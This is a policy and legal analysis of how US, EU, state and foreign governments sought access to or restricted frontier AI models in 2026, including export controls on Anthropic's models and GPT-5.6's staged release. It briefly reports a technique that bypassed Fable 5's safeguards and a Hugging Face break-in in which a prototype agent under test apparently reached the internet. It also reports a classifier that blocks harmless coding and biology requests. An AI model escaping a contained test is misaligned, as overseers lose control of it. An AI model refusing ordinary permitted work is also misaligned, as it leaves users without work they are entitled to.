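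A nationality rule was also a poor way to address a weakness in safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5 with the same alleged weakness, and an American criminal could have exploited it. The weakness also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and went only to selected organisations. Concern about foreign access better explains both the nationality rule and the inclusion of Mythos 5. Albergotti reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House did not raise this during their talks about the order.

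### Whether access to a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual support for concern about that risk, but it knows of no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person.

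Commerce also had to treat use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the customer only sends prompts and receives answers while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS clearly had that power already.

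Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to the model with access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could argue that access to a model is riskier because a rival can use large numbers of its answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. The essay replies that distillation is also only a laborious way of extracting what the developer has not handed over.

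The government has a better argument about the model's answers. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helps somebody build such a tool could therefore count as technology, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The argument about answers would support blocking dangerous ones. Lutnick's letter covered every use, and the argument gives much less support to a ban on foreigners using the model for tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

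Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so little was left for a court to block.

### How Commerce reversed the order

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They wanted to know, as Anthropic did, whether other public models had the same ability, who had tested them, and what Anthropic would have to do to have the controls lifted.

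On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's published assessments from that summer are of Chinese models, so Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict.

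If the account is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the order. Other evidence also casts doubt on the order. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 security specialists asked the White House to lift the restrictions, arguing that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

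Officials may have had secret evidence that would change this account. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. CAISI could have drawn on its earlier work with the model, but it had little time to examine Amazon's finding, because only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter.

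Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for its tests, staff for joint research, and reports on misuse before they are published.

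The two sides had argued for more than two weeks without an agreed measure of how serious a safeguard failure was. Anthropic has since started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a failure on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

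Based on Anthropic's evidence, the failure Amazon reported would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. A government evaluator could score it differently, but officials would at least have to say where they disagreed.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about restricted coding tasks and basic biology questions. The restrictions also affected defenders, because checking code for flaws is hard to distinguish from preparing an attack. Anthropic kept the division between a public and a restricted model in its next release, on 1 September, opening Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

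### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launch, including at meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

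The request came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the national cyber director's office. On 24 June Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Axios described the request as the government's first to an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

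Neither office is known to have cited a legal power. Review under Executive Order 14409 was voluntary, so OpenAI could legally have refused. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models within a day.

On 26 June about 20 organisations received GPT-5.6. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which would not by itself let officials veto any of them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisations they came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether any power company or hospital was among them.

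CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He did not say what the changes were. They may have made the model safer, but without CAISI's results outsiders cannot weigh any safety benefit against the delay.

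On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model publicly. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decided timing and scope.

The denial that the White House had cleared GPT-5.6 was legally correct, because section 3 of the executive order rules out compulsory clearance. An official who confirmed clearance would have been describing the system that the president had said he was not creating. Clearance would also have made the government partly answerable for any harm the model did later. The denial is less convincing as an account of events, because OpenAI had limited its launch at officials' request and widened access after they had finished their tests. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that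 his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. His wording had a legal basis, because Fable 5 needed a licence and GPT-5.6 never did.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A review of the safeguards for customers could not have prevented that month's break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had relaxed those safeguards for its own test.

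### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government knew before launch | The date, and results of some safeguard tests | The model's abilities, from about a month of previews |
| When it intervened | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Legal basis | Export-control letter | A request, with no law cited |
| Criteria | None published | None published; a source cited "Mythos-like" ability |
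| Length | 14 days for approved users of Mythos 5; 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days |
| Cost to users | Sudden loss of a product already in use worldwide | A wait of about two weeks for all but some 20 organisations |
| Evidence made public | Anthropic's account of the tests | OpenAI's announcement and system card |

The two restrictions lasted almost equally long, but the first did far more damage. Businesses had already connected Fable 5 to their own systems, and some had to find a replacement overnight. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos 5 because they were using it through Project Glasswing. By contrast, few customers had come to rely on GPT-5.6 when OpenAI limited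 it.

Early knowledge made the second intervention less disruptive, although officials had notice in both cases. They knew Fable 5's release date and had helped test its safeguards. If they had asked Anthropic for a two-week preview with selected organisations, Amazon's finding would probably have emerged while the model had few users.

The standard that officials applied is unclear. One told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration, and that other models fell below that level. Yet Axios had reported in early May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. Officials may have had a more precise measure in mind, perhaps including the strength of each model's safeguards, but a developer could not have worked it out from what they said. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical thresholds,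 so that every developer would know when the government was likely to act.

### Pressure and voluntary review

Critics argue that these interventions made voluntary review compulsory in practice. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that "this is a de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not dare to defy the White House. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Kessler, who was asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

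The June order cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been working with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. The order may explain why OpenAI accepted terms much stricter than it had expected. OpenAI said publicly that those terms should not become the long-term default.

The administration's defenders can argue that it had to act quickly. On 12 June the framework was still seven weeks from completion, and officials believed that anyone in the world could get dangerous help from a model already on sale. If the weakness had been as serious as they thought, waiting until August would have been reckless. A letter can be written in hours rather than the months a regulation takes. According to Bracy, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic itself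 agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

The need for speed justifies an emergency power, but it does not explain how officials used this one. Lutnick could have sent Anthropic the technical evidence with the letter, or at least shown it to staff with security clearances. He could also have made the order expire after two weeks unless he renewed it and gave reasons. Neither step would have delayed the order much. The GPT-5.6 request is easier to defend because officials made it before launch, tested the model and let the restriction end after 13 days, though they kept their criteria secret in both cases.

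When the government acts on private warnings without published criteria, it also creates bad incentives. A company may now hope to get a competitor's model taken off the market by calling the White House. A developer that learns of a weakness in its own safeguards has more reason to fix it quietly. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in remarks reported by CyberScoop. He had also disliked President Biden's AI rules, but thought companies could at least predict them.

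On balance, the critics are right about the practical effect. A leading American developer can still decline a review of a model as capable as Mythos, but it would risk officials acting against its product, and they have already shown how fast they can do so. The lack of rules in June was a good reason for a temporary measure, but not for keeping the threat in reserve afterwards, as Kessler did. Rozenshtein thinks that Congress will have to set standards and a procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off. In July, Ted Lieu, one of the Democrats who had questioned Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

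## What the law lets regulators demand

The export controls of June 2026 let US officials restrict two models that were already on sale, but gave nobody a right to examine a model before it went on sale. In the European Union, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its weights, and to fine a developer that refuses. It is much less certain that the Commission can do this while only the developer's own staff use the model. California requires large developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, but gives no official a right to access the models themselves.

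### What developers must tell the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer has to test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any large-scale risks it finds. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

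A developer's earliest duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025), developers should estimate, before starting the main training run, how much computing they will use. A notice can therefore arrive long before anybody can test the finished model. But it mainly contains that estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it, so officials would not learn from it whether the model could hack. A developer that wants an exemption should send more, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, so the Commission may get the most detail about models whose developers consider them harmless.

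Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing that they meet these duties. Before signatories put a model on the EU market, they send a Safety and Security Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report covers the risks the developer identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories repeat this risk process before a significant update. That matters because hacking ability can rise between versions, as it did with Mythos Preview.

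The report must also describe how the developer has used the model so far, including to build or check other models. The AI Office should therefore eventually learn about internal use, though perhaps only weeks after it starts. If the developer never offers the model in Europe, the report may never be due.

Incidents have shorter deadlines. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days when a model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

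### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had entered into force six days earlier. It postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the August date for general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not apply to any model in the Mythos class.

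The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice". If these fall short, the Commission can use its formal powers to request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied with the Act.

The AI Office can next test the model, once it has consulted a board of the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can do so only if the documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance because its panel of independent scientists has raised an alert. A request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

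The Act mentions only access over the internet "or further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, is much more detailed. Officials can ask for access to the weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. They can also ask to do anything with the model that the developer's own employees can. This would be AL3, the deepest level of access on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The code of practice, by contrast, calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

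According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

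The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This emergency power is the nearest European equivalent to the American letter that shut down Fable 5, but unlike the letter, it requires at least preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a developer had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model, officials would have to use one of the slower powers.

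### A model that only its developer uses

All of these powers depend on the Act applying to the model. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose *models* on the EU market, and to companies that place AI *systems* on the market or put them into service there. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the software through which people use it or it takes actions. Placing something on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business. Putting a system into service is broader and includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer whose staff are the only users may not have placed its model on the market.

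Two exclusions support that conclusion. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system is on the market or in service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. If the Commission's powers had existed in March 2026, when Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview every day, Anthropic could have answered a request for access by arguing that the Act did not yet cover the model.

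Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the non-profit Apollo Research, sets out how the Commission could reply:

1. To get useful work out of a model, a company connects it to tools and data, which turns it into part of a system.
2. When staff in the EU start using the system, the company has put it into service for its own use there.
3. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market.
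4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply from that day, even if no customer ever sees the model.

On this reading, Article 2(8) protects only the period before staff start using the system. Another exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exclusion is narrow, and borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research as work on a laboratory scale, under controlled conditions, and separate from product development. Under that test, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not a model that writes the company's code. Pistillo concedes that the test is imperfect, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and because a finding about how models learn may soon be used in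 a product.

The third step is the weak point, because parts of Recital 97 support the other side. The recital exempts a model that a company develops and uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which seems to remove the exemption for the models that matter here. But the sentence after that repeats the exclusion for models in research and development. Also, a court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

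The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. An AI company that relied on an unreleased model to build the products it sells in Europe might meet that description, but it could argue that the model was not essential because its engineers would have managed without it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle whether such use counts. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify developers' obligations during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation of them.

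Pistillo's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because without it the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable model. It also fits the duty to notify the Commission before training ends, which would be odd if the regulator had no role before release. But the reading is strongest when some of the company's staff are in Europe. If everyone who uses the model is in California, the company has put nothing into service in the EU. The Commission would then have to rely on a clause about systems whose output people use in the EU, which is much harder to apply to a model's internal work.

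The prototype in the Hugging Face break-in is an even harder case, because OpenAI was testing it. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, Article 2(8) excludes testing, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI intended the test to stay in a closed environment, so the AI Office would have to argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agent reached the internet. No court appears to have considered such a case.

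### A model offered only to partners

The Act's test is whether a model has entered the EU market, which can happen well before public release. A developer that supplies a model commercially to a single bank in Frankfurt has placed it on the market and owes the AI Office the same duties as if it had released the model to everyone.

How the guidelines apply to partners outside the EU depends on what those partners do with the model. If an American software company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the model counts as being on the EU market and its developer is responsible for it. If the developer has clearly ruled out any distribution or use in the EU, the software company takes on the duties instead. But if the American company only uses the model to search its own code for flaws, it has put no system containing the model on the EU market. European customers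 would receive the patches, but the AI Office would probably have no right to the model that found the flaws.

Much of Project Glasswing involved that kind of use. A developer can therefore give a powerful model to dozens of companies whose software runs in European hospitals and still reasonably argue that the Act does not apply. The Act is meant to protect Europeans, yet it also gives the developer a reason to exclude European partners, because including one could trigger the full set of duties.

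The Commission took a wider view in April. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said Anthropic had committed to the code of practice, which covers risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission*, 2026). That commitment gives officials a basis for questions in their talks with the company, but it is weaker than a duty in the Act because signing the code is voluntary.

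### The American reporting duty that ended in 2025

The United States briefly had a rule that largely avoided the problem of internal use, because it applied from the planning of a model onwards. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its potential for powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". This is a good description of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced almost two and a half years later. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

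Section 4.2 of the order directed the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Critics thought this was a strained use of a law about wartime supplies.

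The order required companies to hand over information, but not to give officials access to their models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so a new president could end it without Congress's approval.

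### State laws and federal proposals

California has gone further than the EU on internal use, at least on paper. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, as Pistillo notes. It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

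With three months between summaries, the whole period of internal use before the Mythos Preview announcement could have fallen between two of them. Developers also write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 does not entitle the emergency office to test the models they describe.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that blacked out a city might qualify, but the break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly would not. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of their size.

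New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also set up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which has some relevant experience from supervising banks' cyber security.

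State laws of this kind face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light national regulation.

Illinois's SB 315 and two federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, are part of the same debate. For the agencies that protect power and water, the important questions are whether such a measure entitles officials to access the model as well as receive a report, and whether the developer's duty starts when its own staff begin using the model. A federal law would also need to settle whether states can keep their own reporting requirements. If it replaced California's law without a similar rule on internal use, officials would know less than they do now.

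### Delay, secrecy and competence

If the law compelled access, governments would not have to rely on developers' goodwill to learn what a model can do. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, Britain had no legal power to demand it. A statute can also constrain officials. The European Commission must give reasons and set a deadline when it requests access to a model, and a court can review any fine. Anthropic says the order against Fable 5 came without such reasons.

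A review required by law could delay releases, as developers fear, if nobody could sell a model until an official approved it. The EU's rules carry less of this risk, because a developer that has filed its report can go ahead without the AI Office's approval. Delay is more likely to hurt the regulator, since officials have to consult the board and justify their request, while models can change within weeks. Cooperation can be much quicker: the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to GPT-6 Astra by agreement about a week after its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Commission is therefore right to talk first, as long as developers believe it would use its powers if the talks failed.

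Secrecy is a harder problem. The Commission can make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its next model on them. But logs are one of the main protections that Charnock and colleagues recommend against leaks and misuse, and a developer without them would struggle to find out how its weights had leaked. An independent body could keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak. The regulation does not provide for that, although it requires outside experts to follow security rules.

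The strongest objection at present is about competence. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36 people, and the Commission's planned capacity for cyber evaluations is not due until 2027. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, which can also appoint outside experts after considering any contracts those experts have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Even so, if this small team demanded the weights of a model like Mythos 5, it would have to protect them from foreign spies and run tests that can go wrong, as AISI's did.

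Officials should still have legal powers, but they should use the most intrusive ones sparingly and test on the developer's own servers where possible. The legal gap around internal use is more serious than any shortage of penalties, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers were still testing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". A sensible first step would be to have developers send officials a short, confidential notice when their staff start using a model that has passed a set level of hacking ability. This would take developers little effort, and officials could then decide whether they needed access.

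| Law | Trigger | What the developer must hand over | When | To whom | Maximum penalty | Internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Training will pass 10²⁵ operations | Computing estimate and method | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unclear if the model is never meant for the EU market |
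| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Placing a model on the EU market | Safety and Security Model Report | Before the model goes on the market | AI Office | None for the code itself | The report must describe earlier internal use |
| EU AI Act: Articles 91 and 92 | A request from the Commission | Documents, other information and access, which can include the weights | By the deadline in the request | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed |
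| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developing, or planning to develop, a dual-use model | Training plans, security measures and test results | On a continuing basis | US Commerce Department | None set in the order | Yes, for information only |
| California SB 53 | Large developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Every three months or on the developer's own schedule; 15 days for most incidents | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Yes, for information only |
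| New York RAISE Act (due to take effect January 2027) | A safety incident at a large developer | Incident report | Within 72 hours | New York State | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, for incidents |

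## Access for governments outside the United States

Few governments have a law like the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a model, and that power began only in August 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Japan, India and the EU had to ask for access. Organisations in India and Japan got a Mythos model after about two months, while the EU's cyber agency waited five months. Britain had tested the model by mid-April, but in September it found that American officials could interrupt its access too.

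### Why Washington has a say

A bank in Mumbai or a power company in Lyon runs much of the same software as an American one, so a flaw in Windows or Linux exposes them all. The model that can find the flaw belongs to a company that has to obey US law. A foreign government that wants access to the model therefore needs the developer's agreement and, increasingly, the US administration's.

Governments outside the United States have few alternatives to American developers for access to frontier AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper, cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries.

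The export-control order of June 2026 showed that customers have little protection against losing access. Companies that used Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost them at once, because the order applied to Anthropic and not to the platforms. On 16 June, while the order was in force, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that the US government would refuse these models even to its G7 allies. The outlet is partisan, and the controls ended two weeks later, but in July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* described officials deciding who could use frontier models, a decision developers had previously made themselves.

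Consent can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

### Japan's wait for Mythos

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, promised Japan access to Mythos when he visited Tokyo on 12 May. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, understood that the government and trusted financial institutions would get it. They had not received it by 29 May. A reporter reminded Katayama that she had spoken of two weeks, and she replied that when Americans say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four.

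Katayama suggested two possible reasons why Japanese banks were waiting, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. She said that US officials were probably still deciding how to handle the executive order on AI, which President Trump signed four days later, and that Anthropic's relationship with the US defence department was unresolved.

OpenAI had no such dispute, and its chief strategy officer met Katayama that same day and explained a memorandum under which the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber "in coordination with the U.S. government". She would not name the institutions, but said they were major ones and already OpenAI customers. The contracts were between private companies, so the memorandum did not by itself give Japanese officials a model to test. Katayama hoped to pass what the institutions learned to the country's working group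 on AI threats.

The three largest banks appear to have had access to Mythos by 11 June, 30 days after Bessent's promise. The next day, the US order barred foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5.

Access to one model also did not guarantee notice of the next. On 29 May a reporter asked Katayama about Anthropic's plan to release technology comparable to Mythos to the public. She said that Japan had received no notification and that she had asked OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, about the reports. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public eleven days later.

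### What India asked for and received

Indian companies asked for access first. By 17 April the payments firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns Paytm, had pressed Anthropic to let them test their own systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Nasscom, the software industry's association, asked Anthropic to admit Indian firms to Project Glasswing, arguing that software maintained in India supports systems worldwide.

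India's government negotiated with Anthropic and the US government. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that Indian officials wanted fair access and did not want to favour some companies over others. They also wanted Anthropic's Claude models to run on computers in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*.

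Local hosting would keep sensitive Indian data in India, but it would probably not have protected the country from the June order. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the US letter required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it. So Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy hosted in Mumbai or risk US penalties.

In late May, while the talks continued, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos could exploit, and Infosys was preparing patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software (Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026)). The Takshashila Institution, a research centre in Bengaluru, advised using Claude Security in the meantime, a code-scanning product that then ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold openly.

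On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries included. Anthropic's announcement mentions more than 15 countries but does not name them, and the company declined to name the organisations to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

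The best available figure for India comes from Metro Vaartha, whose unnamed sources said that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some in government and some private, had access. Indian officials had sought much broader access, and nothing in these accounts suggests that India won local hosting. It is also unclear how long the organisations kept the newest version, Mythos 5, because it went offline ten days later and returned first to approved American users.

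### The EU's five months

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos in the spring, according to The Next Web. The model had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, and no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to get the model for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

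IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. A Commission spokesperson quoted in the article said the AI Office would make sure it received Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May. That weekend the company told them it would admit ENISA to Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official confirming that the agency did not yet have the model. The EU first had to arrange secure conditions for using it.

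The two sides then spent months negotiating the terms. One question was how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used its model, according to a Financial Times report cited in Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. This is a serious concern for a cyber agency because anyone who can read its requests may learn which systems it is worried about. The June export controls were also an obstacle.

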